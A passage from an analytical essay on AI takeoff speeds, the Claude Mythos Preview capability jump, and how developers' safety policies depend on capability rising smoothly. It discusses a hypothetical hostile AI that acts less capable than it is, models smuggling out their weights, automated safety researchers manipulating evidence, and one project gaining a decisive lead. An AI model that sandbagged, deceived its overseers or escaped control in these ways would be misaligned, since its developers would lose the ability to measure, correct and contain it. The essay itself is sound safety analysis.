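Genewein and colleagues are less willing to give a figure, and they consider a different gap. It runs from AGI that matches the median person on most cognitive tasks to artificial superintelligence (ASI) that outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years. With low confidence, they expect AI either to plateau for a while before AGI or to go from AGI to a weak form of ASI "relatively smoothly". They argue that progress would stop exactly at human level only if several obstacles turned out to be hard limits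 at once.

They make an exception for an intelligence explosion, which they can't rule out and which could make the transition quite rapid. Their "smoothly" therefore refers at least partly to calendar time, whereas approximate continuity would still hold during an explosion. Samuel Albanie co-authored both DeepMind papers, so the difference probably reflects loose wording more than a change of mind.

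One of the routes to ASI that Genewein and colleagues describe needs no improvement in any individual system. A developer could run human-level systems in ever larger groups, and the groups might achieve what no member could alone. The inputs could then rise suddenly. Keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. A laboratory with AI researchers could increase their number by a similar factor within hours by moving chips from other work. Genewein and colleagues hope that "multi-agent scaling laws" will show how much smarter a group becomes as it grows, which is not yet known.

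They also doubt that AGI will arrive as a single transformative event. If progress keeps accelerating, they think a series of large changes across science and technology is more likely.

### Whether weaker systems will give warning

In Christiano's version of takeoff, it becomes obvious that something enormous is happening before the situation is desperate. People can test systems slightly below human level, see how those systems respond, and bring in governments.

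If capability is continuous in inputs, a model trained with an intermediate amount of input should have intermediate abilities. But somebody has to train that model, and it may not stay at the frontier for long. Suppose people would be alarmed only by systems whose inputs were within one order of magnitude of a dangerous level. If inputs grew by one order of magnitude a year, people would have a year to react. At ten orders of magnitude a year, they would have about five weeks. A frontier training run can take longer than that, so a laboratory might never train a model in the alarming range before reaching the dangerous level.

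The warning may also stay inside one company. If a developer uses each model privately for six months before releasing it, and effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year, the public sees models with about a third of the effective compute of the best ones. If it grows by ten orders of magnitude a year, the public is five orders of magnitude behind, which is more than Davidson's entire best-guess gap.

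Even public warnings can be easy to miss. To illustrate Yudkowsky's view, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* imagines an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. When it goes from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a third-tier journal, and when it goes from 66 to 200, society becomes unrecognisable. The growth rate is constant, but only someone who already had the right measure could have predicted the later change.

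An AI system might also hide what it can do. In another example from the same account, a hostile system has an IQ of 200, doubles it every six months and needs 800 to build a decisive weapon. Its best strategy is to spend a year acting less capable than it is. Its capability would then grow continuously, but its measured capability would stay flat and suddenly jump. Honest systems would also be hard to measure, though the problem is milder. Genewein and colleagues know of no practical benchmark for general ability beyond human level.

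Barnett is more hopeful because, if each system is only slightly better than the last, developers can use existing AI to monitor new AI and shut down systems that misbehave. He expects failures to resemble a bad product launch, such as Windows Vista, more than sudden world domination. This is a fair inference when the steps between *deployed* systems are small. But approximate continuity implies only that the steps are small relative to the change in inputs, and a developer can increase inputs by a very large amount in one step.

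### Whether one project could take a decisive lead

Daniel Kokotajlo had several times heard the argument that because technological jumps are very rare, a single AI project is unlikely to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to take over the world. He disagreed in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019), and later restated and corrected his own argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*.

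He argues that during and after the Industrial Revolution, a technological lead of 30 years was plausibly enough for one power to dominate the rest. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, the necessary lead might shrink proportionally, to between 0.3 and 3 years. Leads of that length are fairly common today. A project that had one at the beginning of takeoff and kept it for a few years could therefore gain a decisive advantage, even without a sudden jump in technology.

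The growth equation for automated research shows how this could happen. Suppose that, in the example with returns to research effort of $r = 1.5$, two laboratories follow the same curve and share nothing, but one automates its research six months before the other.

| Months since the leader automated | Leader's software efficiency | Follower's software efficiency | Leader's advantage | In index points |
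|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.4× | 2 |
| 46 | 110 | 33 | 3.4× | 8 |
| 52 | 900 | 110 | 8× | 14 |
| 55 | 7,200 | 270 | 27× | 21 |

The last column counts each doubling of efficiency as 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. By month 55 the leader is 21 points ahead, a little less than the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, even though both laboratories are still on the curve and the follower is still six months behind. The last rows shouldn't be taken literally, because limits on chips, experiments or training time would probably slow both laboratories before then. But the leader's lead in points grows for as long as growth keeps accelerating.

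#### The mistake Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo later decided that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Two identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart move further apart as they accelerate, but the second stays three seconds behind. Public research acts like a strong wind that pushes both cars. If the wind provides most of the acceleration, the distance between them grows a little and the lead in seconds shrinks a lot.

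Suppose a project has 100 ideas that nobody else has, and the field produces 100 ideas a year. The project is a year ahead. If the field speeds up tenfold, mostly through discoveries that everyone can use, the same 100 ideas give it a lead of about five weeks. To stay a year ahead, the project would need to have 1,000 such ideas. Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, although he still thinks a decisive advantage is possible if one company does a large part of the research. He guesses that a 30% share at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough.

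Some of the replies favour Kokotajlo's first view. One commenter suggested that leaks and spying, being largely social, might not speed up as much as the technology does, which would make it easier to hoard ideas. Kokotajlo agreed that this would help the leader but wasn't sure it would outweigh the shrinking lead. Another commenter asked whether a decisive advantage depends on the lead in ideas rather than in time. He answered "Maybe" and called his own model a bit janky. If it does depend on ideas, the correction is much weaker, since the leader's stock of private ideas can keep growing while its lead in months shrinks.

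Christiano accepts that a major world power could pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that it would need less and less time to do so as progress accelerated. He doubts that a smaller entity such as a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replies that a company needn't fight a government if it can gain control of one, for example through lobbying. Barnett also thinks that one nation or company might pull far ahead. Rifles improved gradually over decades, but nations rich enough to make them still had a large strategic advantage over nations that weren't.

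Approximate continuity removes one way of gaining a decisive lead, a sudden leap by a project that was level with its rivals, but a project could still gain one without such a leap. How far ahead it could get depends on how much rivals share or steal, who controls the chips and how quickly growth accelerates.

### Whether the economy will change first

Christiano expects a slow takeoff, which he defines as one where world output doubles over a four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. Output now takes about 25 years to double, so a four-year doubling would be hard to overlook. The forecast depends on useful AI systems existing at an intermediate stage, which continuity supports, and on businesses having time to put them to work.

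Suppose firms need two years to make full use of a new system. In a three-year takeoff, AI would become able to do all cognitive work while firms were still using systems from the end of the first year. In a ten-month takeoff, they would still be using systems from more than a year before takeoff began. Similarly, one reason Davidson did not define takeoff by economic growth is that bottlenecks could delay or limit the effect of explosive progress on output.

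Slow deployment could even make Christiano's forecast come true without providing any warning. Output might double in four years, and later in one year, long after the most capable systems had become superhuman, because the rest of the economy was still catching up. The order of the doublings shows how quickly output accelerated, but not what the best AI could do at the time.

Regulation adds to the delay. Yudkowsky has said seriously that AI might destroy the world before the average person can buy a self-driving car. Even if AI learned to drive safely several years before it became dangerous, companies might spend those years trying to get permission to sell the cars, while AI could cause a catastrophe without anyone's approval.

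Developers may also prefer to keep their computing power for themselves. Genewein and colleagues note that much of the coming decade's extra effective compute could go to AI research or large simulations instead of serving customers. If research brings a higher return than sales, the most capable systems may have little visible effect on the economy while they are improving fastest.

The economy could also change a great deal while the best systems barely improve. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better hardware and software cut the computing cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. If that continued, a job costing $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. Ordinary businesses could then afford work that only the richest laboratories can pay for now, even if no one had built a more capable model.

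## The capability jump of Claude Mythos Preview as a test case

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but gave access only to selected partners, largely because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Its general capability was also well above the company's earlier trend. Few breaks in an AI trend over time are so thoroughly documented in public, so this is a good case for asking what evidence would show a break relative to compute and research effort.

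### Anthropic's index and the slope ratio

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model introduces the company's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It uses the same statistical method but adds many internal benchmarks. The data cover about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public collection. Few models have scores on both the internal and the public benchmarks, so Anthropic warns that its index scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

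Anthropic plotted its own models against time, keeping only the best setting of each model and only models that beat all earlier ones. It then chose a breakpoint, fitted one straight line to the models before it and another to the models after it, and compared the two:

$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{\text{points gained per year after the breakpoint}}{\text{points gained per year before it}}.$$

Anthropic tried each of the three models before Mythos Preview as the breakpoint, and found that the slope after it was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it. The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Opus 4.6.

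The answer varies so much because the late segment contains so few models. Opus 4.6 came out two months before Mythos Preview, so with Opus 4.6 as the breakpoint, the late slope depends almost entirely on one new model. In its system card for Opus 4.7, Anthropic fitted a line to the eight frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points a year, and found Mythos Preview 5.8 points above it. Two months at the old pace would have added 2.3 points. If Opus 4.6 was on the line, Mythos Preview gained about 8 points over it. An error of 3 points either way, roughly the width of Anthropic's error bars, would put the new pace between 2.2 and 4.9 times the old one.

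The error bars may also be too narrow. Anthropic produced them by recalculating the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. For a simple average, this method gives error bars half as wide as they should be, and something similar probably applies here. The method also can't detect a bias that runs through the whole collection. Anthropic considers the choice of benchmarks its greatest uncertainty, since a different reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. Most of the benchmarks are too easy for the model, which makes its score harder to estimate precisely.

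Anthropic tested the result by leaving out families of benchmarks and groups of models. It also recalculated the index as of each past release to see whether every new model had looked like a break at the time. It calls the slope ratio relatively stable in one passage but says in another that the size of the bend "varies significantly" with such changes. The bend is probably real, though no particular ratio is reliable.

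### Why Anthropic does not credit AI with the bend

The cause of the bend matters to Anthropic because of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it uses to decide what safeguards its models need. One threshold in the policy is reached when AI roughly doubles the pace of AI progress. The slope ratios fall on both sides of 2, so Anthropic gives four reasons to think that AI-accelerated research did not cause the bend.

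The most direct evidence is that human researchers made the advances. Anthropic interviewed them, and they had worked without significant help from the weaker models available at the time. The company admits that this is the evidence it can least substantiate in public, because the details are sensitive. Outside reviewers received more information, but everyone else has to trust the company's account.

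Another reason is that the slope up to Mythos Preview reflects the work that went into building it, so Mythos Preview can't have caused that slope. Earlier models might still have sped up the work.

Anthropic also argues that more productive researchers don't speed up progress in proportion. It asked technical staff how much more they got done with Mythos Preview than with no AI at all, and the geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. (The survey was an informal, opt-in poll with 130 responses.) Promising ideas still need compute for testing at scale, so Anthropic estimates that overall progress sped up less than twofold. Doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times larger, or roughly 40-fold. If progress rises as a fixed power $e$ of productivity, that implies

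$$40^{e} = 2, \quad \text{so} \quad e \approx 0.19 \quad \text{and} \quad 4^{0.19} \approx 1.3.$$

The fourfold gain would then make progress only about 1.3 times as fast.

Outsiders can't inspect the data behind this estimate, but they can compare it with others. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, the writer Benjamin Todd reports that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, puts the true productivity gain at around 1.6-fold. Todd estimates that this would make overall progress about 1.2 times as fast. Those two figures imply an exponent of about 0.39, so a fourfold productivity gain would speed up progress 1.7-fold, and a gain of only sixfold would double its speed. Mythos Preview stays under the threshold by either calculation, but on Todd's figures the next model or two could cross it.

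The same arithmetic gives a check that doesn't depend on Anthropic's interviews. According to Todd, staff said in February that Opus 4.6 made them about twice as productive, at the median. With an exponent of 0.19 or 0.39, that speeds up progress by 14% or 31%, but even the lowest slope ratio requires a speedup of 86%. The real effect was probably smaller still, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and staff already had some help from AI during the earlier period. AI assistance therefore looks too weak to explain the bend, unless the bend is much smaller than Anthropic measured.

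The remaining reason is that early reports of breakthroughs turned out to be overstated. In the first weeks of internal use, staff claimed several times that Mythos Preview had independently delivered a major research contribution. Anthropic followed up and found that the contributions were real, but smaller than they had seemed or different in kind. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out a plan that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges that checking only the positive claims introduces some selection bias. These cases are weak evidence about what caused the bend, because outsiders can't check them and they concern what Mythos Preview did after it was built.

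### How far ahead the model was

At 13.6 points a year, a gap of 5.8 points equals about five months of progress. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, was only 1.0 point above the line, or less than a month ahead. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the company admitted its new public model was the weaker of the two.

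The five-month figure also depends on the date assigned to the model. Anthropic's staff had been using an early version since 24 February, six weeks before the announcement. Dating the final model to 24 February would put it another 1.6 points above the line. That adjustment would be too large, because the final version came later and other models are also used internally before release, but it shows how much a publication date can matter when the late segment lasts only two months.

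Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) measures only cybersecurity skill. It combines about fifteen benchmarks into one index and finds that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Some commentators had thought the two models were equal, partly because several older benchmarks were close to their ceilings. Others were comparing GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good as GPT-5.5, rather than the stronger version that Anthropic's partners received in April.

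Most of those benchmarks test whether a model can exploit a known weakness. It is less clear whether Mythos Preview was equally far ahead at finding weaknesses. Epoch AI counted 142% more serious vulnerabilities across 21 organisations in April than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using its models, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library that several AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and reported four that weren't real.

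#### Catching up with rivals

The writer Ramez Naam converted Anthropic's scores to Epoch AI's scale to compare Claude models with other companies' models. According to the blogger thezvi's summary in *Claude Mythos #3*, Claude models had consistently scored well below OpenAI's, and Mythos Preview moved narrowly ahead. Naam concluded that Anthropic had departed from its own earlier trend but that progress across all laboratories had not accelerated.

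Greenblatt disputes that the comparison means anything, according to thezvi. Anthropic itself warns that the link between its scores and the public ones is thin, which gives some reason for doubt. Todd has also heard that Anthropic set the zero of its scale using the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which would make the converted score slightly too high. Correcting this would bring Mythos Preview closer to the trend across all laboratories. A reader of Todd's article pointed out that Naam's chart and Anthropic's use the same data, so they aren't independent measurements.

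The blogger thezvi finds the comparison meaningful but thinks the right test is to compare Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models. If the index has always underrated Claude models, it should underrate Mythos Preview too, and a model that suddenly stops underperforming has still broken a trend. This argument is convincing for predicting the next Claude model. Naam's comparison is more relevant to whether the best AI available anywhere has jumped in capability, if the conversion is sound.

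### What each explanation implies about inputs

Whether the bend was also a jump relative to compute and research effort depends on what caused it.

#### A larger training run

thezvi argues that Mythos Preview should be above the trend of Anthropic's Opus models because it benefits from its larger size as well as the passage of time. Todd notes that it costs about five times as much to use, which suggests that it has about five times as many parameters. Nobody outside Anthropic knows its training compute, and the table shows how much depends on that figure. The table uses the slope that Cunningham and colleagues took for Epoch AI's index, about 4.5 points for each doubling of training compute, which is only a rough guide to Anthropic's version of the index.

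| Training compute relative to Opus 4.6 | Gain expected from compute alone | Actual gain of about 8 points |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 0 points | 8 points more than expected |
| 2× | 4.5 points | 3.5 points more |
| 5× (five times the parameters, same amount of text) | 10 points | 2 points less |
| 25× (five times the parameters, five times the text) | 21 points | 13 points less |

So relative to compute, the same jump over time could be much larger than a forecaster should have expected, about as large, or smaller. Price doesn't show which, because it reflects the cost of running the model and the company's margin, neither of which indicates how long training lasted.

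If a larger training run explains the jump, approximate continuity holds, because compute rose first. The developer would still have taken a big step between tested models. Todd adds that a company can't keep increasing compute that fast, so such a run would bring forward some of the progress people expected later.

#### A research insight

Anthropic attributes the gain to specific advances by human researchers. If those advances took an ordinary amount of work and would have improved a model trained with the same compute, capability jumped relative to inputs. Of the proposed causes, only this one would clearly count against approximate continuity. Testing it would require knowing how many researcher-hours and how much experimental compute went into the advances, and comparing the old and new methods at the same scale.

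The insight and the larger run may not be separate causes. In thezvi's view, Anthropic worked out how to train a model of this size usefully. If so, the discovery and the extra compute would each have achieved less without the other, and the 8 points can't be divided between them. A forecaster who extrapolated the returns from smaller models would then have predicted too small a gain.

Early signs during training suggested very strong general capabilities, and for the first time Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review before allowing wide internal use. But whether the jump broke the continuity assumption depends on what could be predicted before training, which is harder than noticing strong results during a run. If Anthropic recorded a forecast based on smaller runs before it trained the model, publishing that forecast would be more informative than any slope ratio.

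#### Catching up

Saying that Anthropic caught up with its rivals describes the result more than the cause. If Anthropic bought more compute, its capability rose with its inputs. If it adopted methods its rivals already had, it made a large gain from little research of its own, although other laboratories had already done that research.

That second case is a jump if one counts only Anthropic's inputs, because the company's own spending would not have led it to expect a model that capable. It is not a jump for the field as a whole, where earlier research had already produced equally capable models. Counting only Anthropic's inputs is more useful for planning, because a company's safety tests have to work on its own next model. To identify this case, an outsider would need to know which methods were new to Anthropic and which were new to everyone.

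#### The choice of benchmarks

The index might also exaggerate the jump. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's version contains more programming and agentic tasks than Epoch AI's, which gives more weight to advanced mathematics. If Mythos Preview improved mainly at programming, its general capability may have stayed close to the trend, and approximate continuity is consistent with occasional leaps in narrow skills.

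Anthropic could test this by publishing the score on each benchmark, or by recalculating the trend without its internal benchmarks. Outsiders don't even have a list of index values, so *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post on the statistics blog abstatisticalconsulting, had to read them off the published graph.

Some evidence suggests that the improvement wasn't just an effect of the benchmarks. Outside testers gave the model an unpublished machine learning problem, and it rediscovered four of five key insights, while Opus 4.6 found two. Anthropic reports an estimate that an experienced engineer would have needed between several days and a week. However, the problem had clear, fast feedback, which suits AI systems unusually well. Epoch AI's cybersecurity index also supports a real jump, but cybersecurity is another skill that depends heavily on programming, so the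 index is weak evidence that the improvement was broad.

### Whether later models kept the faster pace

Todd considered two other explanations. AI might have been learning general planning skills that would make progress faster and faster, or AI assistance might already have sped up Anthropic's research about threefold. If either is right, models after Mythos Preview should rise increasingly far above the old trend. A larger training run, a single insight or a round of catching up would raise capability only once, and progress could then continue at its old pace.

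Anthropic's next frontier model, Mythos 5, scored 161.3 in June, up from 158.9 for Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 5 scored 162.1 in late July. The table compares these scores with forecasts that extend from Mythos Preview's score at the old slope or at the two faster slopes from the April graph.

| Model | Score (95% interval) | At 13.6 points a year | At 28.8 | At 67.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 161.3 (157.3–165.4) | 161.3 | 163.9 | 170.5 |
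| Opus 5 | 162.1 (158.0–167.3) | 162.9 | 167.4 | 178.9 |

In its June system card, Anthropic concluded that the Mythos Preview jump had "simply shifted up" the old trend, with no sign of compounding gains. The figures fit that conclusion well and rule out the steepest slope, but the evidence against the milder slope is weaker. The milder slope's forecast for Mythos 5 is within the error bars, and its forecast for Opus 5 is only just outside them. The starting score for Mythos Preview is also uncertain, so a modest lasting acceleration remains possible.

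METR also tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR judged the results consistent with a roughly on-trend advance. But METR could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities, so the results are at best moderate support for the continuity assumption.

At first, the Opus models seemed to confirm that Mythos Preview was above the old trend because of its size. Opus 4.7 was almost exactly on the trend line, and the blogger thezvi, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, took this as a measure of how much Mythos Preview had gained from being larger. Opus 4.8 was also on the line, and Anthropic (2026) reported in May that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview. Opus 5 was then the first Opus model above the trend, and it matched Mythos 5. If Opus 5 is smaller than the Mythos models, extra size can't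 fully explain their lead over the old trend. Opus 5 may have learned from a Mythos model's outputs, in which case some of the compute used to train that Mythos model should count as an input to Opus 5.

In July, Anthropic again saw no new change of slope but called the picture "not conclusive". It also wrote that AI's effect on its research was "short" of doubling the pace of progress, where in June it had written "well short". Anthropic publishes few of the measurements behind either judgement, so the difference in wording may mean nothing.

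Anthropic reports that September's Mythos 5.1 matches or exceeds Mythos 5 across its internal cybersecurity tests. This doesn't suggest another jump of the same size, but the internal results can't replace a score on the index.

Even a clear return to the old slope would leave continuity in inputs untested without figures for Anthropic's compute and research effort after April.

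## How safety plans rely on the assumption, and where they can fail

A developer has to prepare safeguards for its next model before anyone knows what that model can do. If capability could jump to any level without warning, the developer would need safeguards that work for arbitrarily capable AI, and nobody knows how to build those. Shah and colleagues use approximate continuity to justify a less demanding plan, in which each generation of models helps the developer prepare for the next.

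### Testing one step at a time

The developer repeats four steps:

1. Measure what the current model can do, and check that the current safeguards work on it.
2. Extrapolate to the capabilities that could plausibly appear over the next few scale-ups.
3. Build safeguards for those capabilities before training the models that might have them.
4. Train the next model, test it, correct any assumption that proved wrong, and start again.

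In the notation used earlier, let $\hat{C}(u+s)$ be the forecast for the next model and $\varepsilon$ the largest error in that forecast. Let $K$ be the highest capability that the developer's safeguards can handle. It is safe to go ahead if

$$\hat{C}(u+s) + \varepsilon \le K.$$

Approximate continuity keeps $\varepsilon$ small but does not raise $K$. A developer could forecast its next model perfectly and still not know how to make it safe. In that case the inequality fails and the developer should stop.

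Shah and colleagues give two examples of safeguards that could be built in advance. A developer could improve its detection of misuse as its models get better at hacking. It could also strengthen its sandboxes, the sealed-off computer systems in which it runs models, before any model can smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Both take time to build, so even a rough forecast of when they will be needed is valuable.

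A forecast is useful only if the developer extrapolates the right trend, and the developer may not know everything its current model can do. Shah and colleagues therefore recommend releasing models gradually, because users are likely to discover abilities that the developer missed. This works well when an ability is harmless in today's model and would become dangerous only in a later one, but if the ability is already dangerous, the public has it before the developer learns about it.

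The plan leaves some problems for later, including new risks from superintelligence. This is reasonable if continuity holds, because a developer will then build many intermediate models before facing those risks. But continuity doesn't guarantee enough time between one model and the next.

### Test intervals and safety buffers

In September 2023, Anthropic (2023) put numbers on this argument in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised to test for dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. It designed the tests to give a warning before a model became dangerous. It aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, meaning that a model that triggered the warning would need about six times as much effective compute to become dangerous.

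The buffer was larger than the test interval so that a model would be tested between the warning level and the dangerous level. If a model fell just short of the warning level at one test, its effective compute could be almost four times the warning level by the next, still below the buffer's limit of six times. If a test gave a warning and the necessary safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training. If a model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

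One of the planned tests shows how a buffer might work. It used tasks that would take an expert between two and eight hours, such as a model might need to do if it were to survive on its own. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries, and passing half of the tasks set off the warning. If the model has the same chance $p$ of success on every try, it reaches that level on average when

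$$1 - (1-p)^{10} = 0.5, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx 6.7\%.$$

A model could therefore set off the warning while still failing 14 times out of 15. That is a comfortable margin in reliability, but it's hard to say how much effective compute it represents.

Anthropic had the same difficulty. Its page of policy updates (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 review of how well it had kept its promises. It had finished one round of tests three days late, and some tests had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason in writing or picking the best of several answers. In one domain, the company had not designed the tests to establish the sixfold buffer. It could not yet predict buffers with confidence, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic considered the risk minimal "at present, where capability improvements happen more smoothly with scale", which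 means it was using approximate continuity in place of a measured buffer.

Later versions of the policy moved away from fixed multiples, as the table shows.

| Version | When Anthropic tests or reports | How it allows for further gains |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Warning designed to come a factor of six before danger |
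| 2.1 (March 2025) | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of fine-tuning and elicitation gains | A case that the model is unlikely to reach a threshold without surprising advances in post-training |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | A Risk Report every three to six months, and extra analyses of some more capable models | The company's own assessment of the remaining risk |

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) measured elicitation gains in months because the company had no better way to estimate their effect. This is a weakness if AI speeds up research, because six months of work could then produce far larger gains than it does today. Large gains could also come all at once. On some tests, the gain from early reasoning models (equivalent to about ten times the pretraining compute) exceeded all of the original buffer.

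Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also sets its reporting schedule by the calendar. It gives an example in which effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, so doubling the pace of progress would mean 81-fold growth. Effective compute would then rise ninefold, instead of threefold, between two reports six months apart. The policy partly provides for this by requiring Anthropic to publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model it uses internally poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. But this depends on the company noticing the change and judging it significant.

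The AI governance research organisation GovAI reviewed the rewrite in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, which says the new reports improve transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting. The review also raises the concern that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first version, according to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of version 3.0. Under Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as Shah and colleagues describe it, the company defines capability levels at which misuse could cause severe harm and links each level to a test score. It then forecasts when its models will reach that score and schedules its safeguards accordingly. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also sets capability levels, including one called Critical.

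#### Why a circular measure can still be useful

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic estimated effective compute from a model's performance, for example its prediction error on a set of test text. Because the measure is derived from performance, it can't test approximate continuity, but it is useful as an alarm. If a new method makes a model unexpectedly good, the model's effective compute rises by definition and a test becomes due. The alarm misses only gains that don't show up in the performance measure the company tracks.

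Claude Mythos Preview provides a rough check on whether the original test interval and buffer were large enough for a real surprise. At the earlier rate of 4.5 index points per doubling of compute, its 8-point gain over Opus 4.6 is equivalent to a 3.4-fold rise in compute, which is less than one test interval and well within a sixfold buffer. This is mildly reassuring about general capability, but less so about any particular dangerous skill, which could have risen by more.

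### How much time a buffer buys

If effective compute grows by a factor of $g$ each year, an $m$-fold rise takes

$$t = 12 \times \frac{\ln m}{\ln g} \text{ months}.$$

If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a developer that tests at every fourfold rise will test every 7.2 months. At 10,000-fold growth a year, it will test every 1.8 months. If a safeguard takes three months to build, effective compute rises 1.8-fold in that time in the slower case and tenfold in the faster one, so the buffer has to cover at least that much growth.

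It really has to cover more, because the warning may come late. If a model falls just short of the warning level at one test, the developer finds out only at the next, after another fourfold rise. That leaves a factor of 1.5 from the original sixfold buffer, which lasts about two months at tenfold growth and 16 days at 10,000-fold growth. If testing takes $a$ months and building the safeguard takes $d$ months, a developer that wants to keep training throughout needs a buffer of

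$$B \ge m \times g^{(a+d)/12}.$$

The table uses fourfold test intervals, three months to build a safeguard, and one month for testing, which is about what Anthropic aimed for in 2025.

| Growth in effective compute per year | Time between tests | Rise during one month of testing | Rise while building the safeguard | Buffer needed to avoid a pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10× | 7.2 months | 1.2× | 1.8× | 8.6× |
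| 100× | 3.6 months | 1.5× | 3.2× | 19× |
| 10,000× | 1.8 months | 2.2× | 10× | 86× |

Even at tenfold growth, which is close to recent rates, a sixfold buffer would not always have been enough without a pause, and Anthropic's first policy allowed for this by including a pause. The buffer was mainly meant to leave room to stop before the danger, and it would fail at this only if training continued past the warning.

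A developer could instead make the buffer larger, but then it needs tests that can detect a danger at much lower levels of effective compute. A model trained with one eighty-sixth of the dangerous amount might score zero on every realistic test, as models often do on long tasks until shortly before they begin to succeed. The developer could also test more often. Halving the interval to a twofold rise would cut the required buffer in the bottom row from 86 to 43, but the developer would have to run a month-long test every 27 days.

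The last option is to start building safeguards before any warning, based on a forecast. DeepMind favours this approach, which works at any speed of AI progress as long as the forecasts are good and somebody knows what to build. It also depends more on approximate continuity than the other options do.

### Whether safety work can keep up

In their interview, Filan asked Samuel Albanie of DeepMind how step-by-step testing could work if progress became too fast for people to follow. Filan imagines such testing as a person running an experiment, thinking about the result and then working on a fix, all of which takes calendar time.

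Albanie answered that the developer would keep measuring its models' research abilities and projecting its safety buffers into the future. As progress sped up, it would run the checks more often. If it could not do the necessary tests and fixes in time, it would have to stop.

Filan tested this with an example. Suppose a developer knows that its safeguards will hold for the next doubling of research effort, and starts preparing new ones once effort has risen 1.3-fold. If effort doubles every three days, the developer has about 45 hours to finish them, and if the doubling time falls to a day and a half, it has about 22. Filan concluded that AI systems would have to do much of the safety work, and Albanie agreed that this was a "fairly foundational component" of the plan if AI progress is fast.

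Albanie explained that DeepMind is pursuing varied research projects for now, but would concentrate on automated safety research if progress accelerated. That would be a substantial change, since Shah and colleagues write that their approach is not primarily aimed at building AI that can do safety research.

#### Equal speed-ups

Shah and colleagues suggest that a sudden leap in calendar time would look more ordinary if plotted against the amount of thinking that had gone into preparing for it. This is true when AI speeds up work on safeguards as much as it speeds up growth in effective compute. Suppose that effective compute grows tenfold a year and a safeguard takes three months to build. Effective compute grows by a factor of 1.8 in those three months, so the developer needs a buffer of that size. If AI speeds up both processes tenfold, effective compute grows by ten orders of magnitude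 a year, but the safeguard takes only nine days, so the developer needs the same buffer.

If AI speeds up safety work only fivefold, the safeguard takes 18 days and the buffer has to cover a 3.2-fold increase in effective compute. If one month of the work can't be sped up, effective compute rises nearly sevenfold during that month alone, which is more than Anthropic's original buffer.

Some safety work seems to have fixed delays. Anthropic supported a large laboratory trial to measure how much its models could help people with dangerous biology. The results were ambiguous, partly because such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. This happened at the pace of AI progress in 2025 and early 2026, when humans did most of the research.

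Safety work is also likely to fall behind if automated research favours skills that are easy to check, because there is no quick way to check that a model won't deceive its developer in a new situation.

#### Trusting the automated researchers

Albanie's answer also requires the AI systems that do the safety work to be trustworthy. A developer would use each aligned model to help align its successor, an approach known as bootstrapping. Albanie acknowledged that bootstrapping faces many significant challenges, and thought it highly plausible that developers would have to stop because they couldn't make a strong enough case for continuing.

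Anthropic recommends particular caution at this stage. If AI systems produce much of the research behind a risk assessment and are also good at deception, they could manipulate the evidence people use to judge them. Approximate continuity helps somewhat, because each model would be only slightly more capable than the one checking it. But small errors can build up over successive handovers. If each handover had a 95% chance of preserving the developer's intentions, ten handovers would have only about a 60% chance of preserving them.

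#### Stopping

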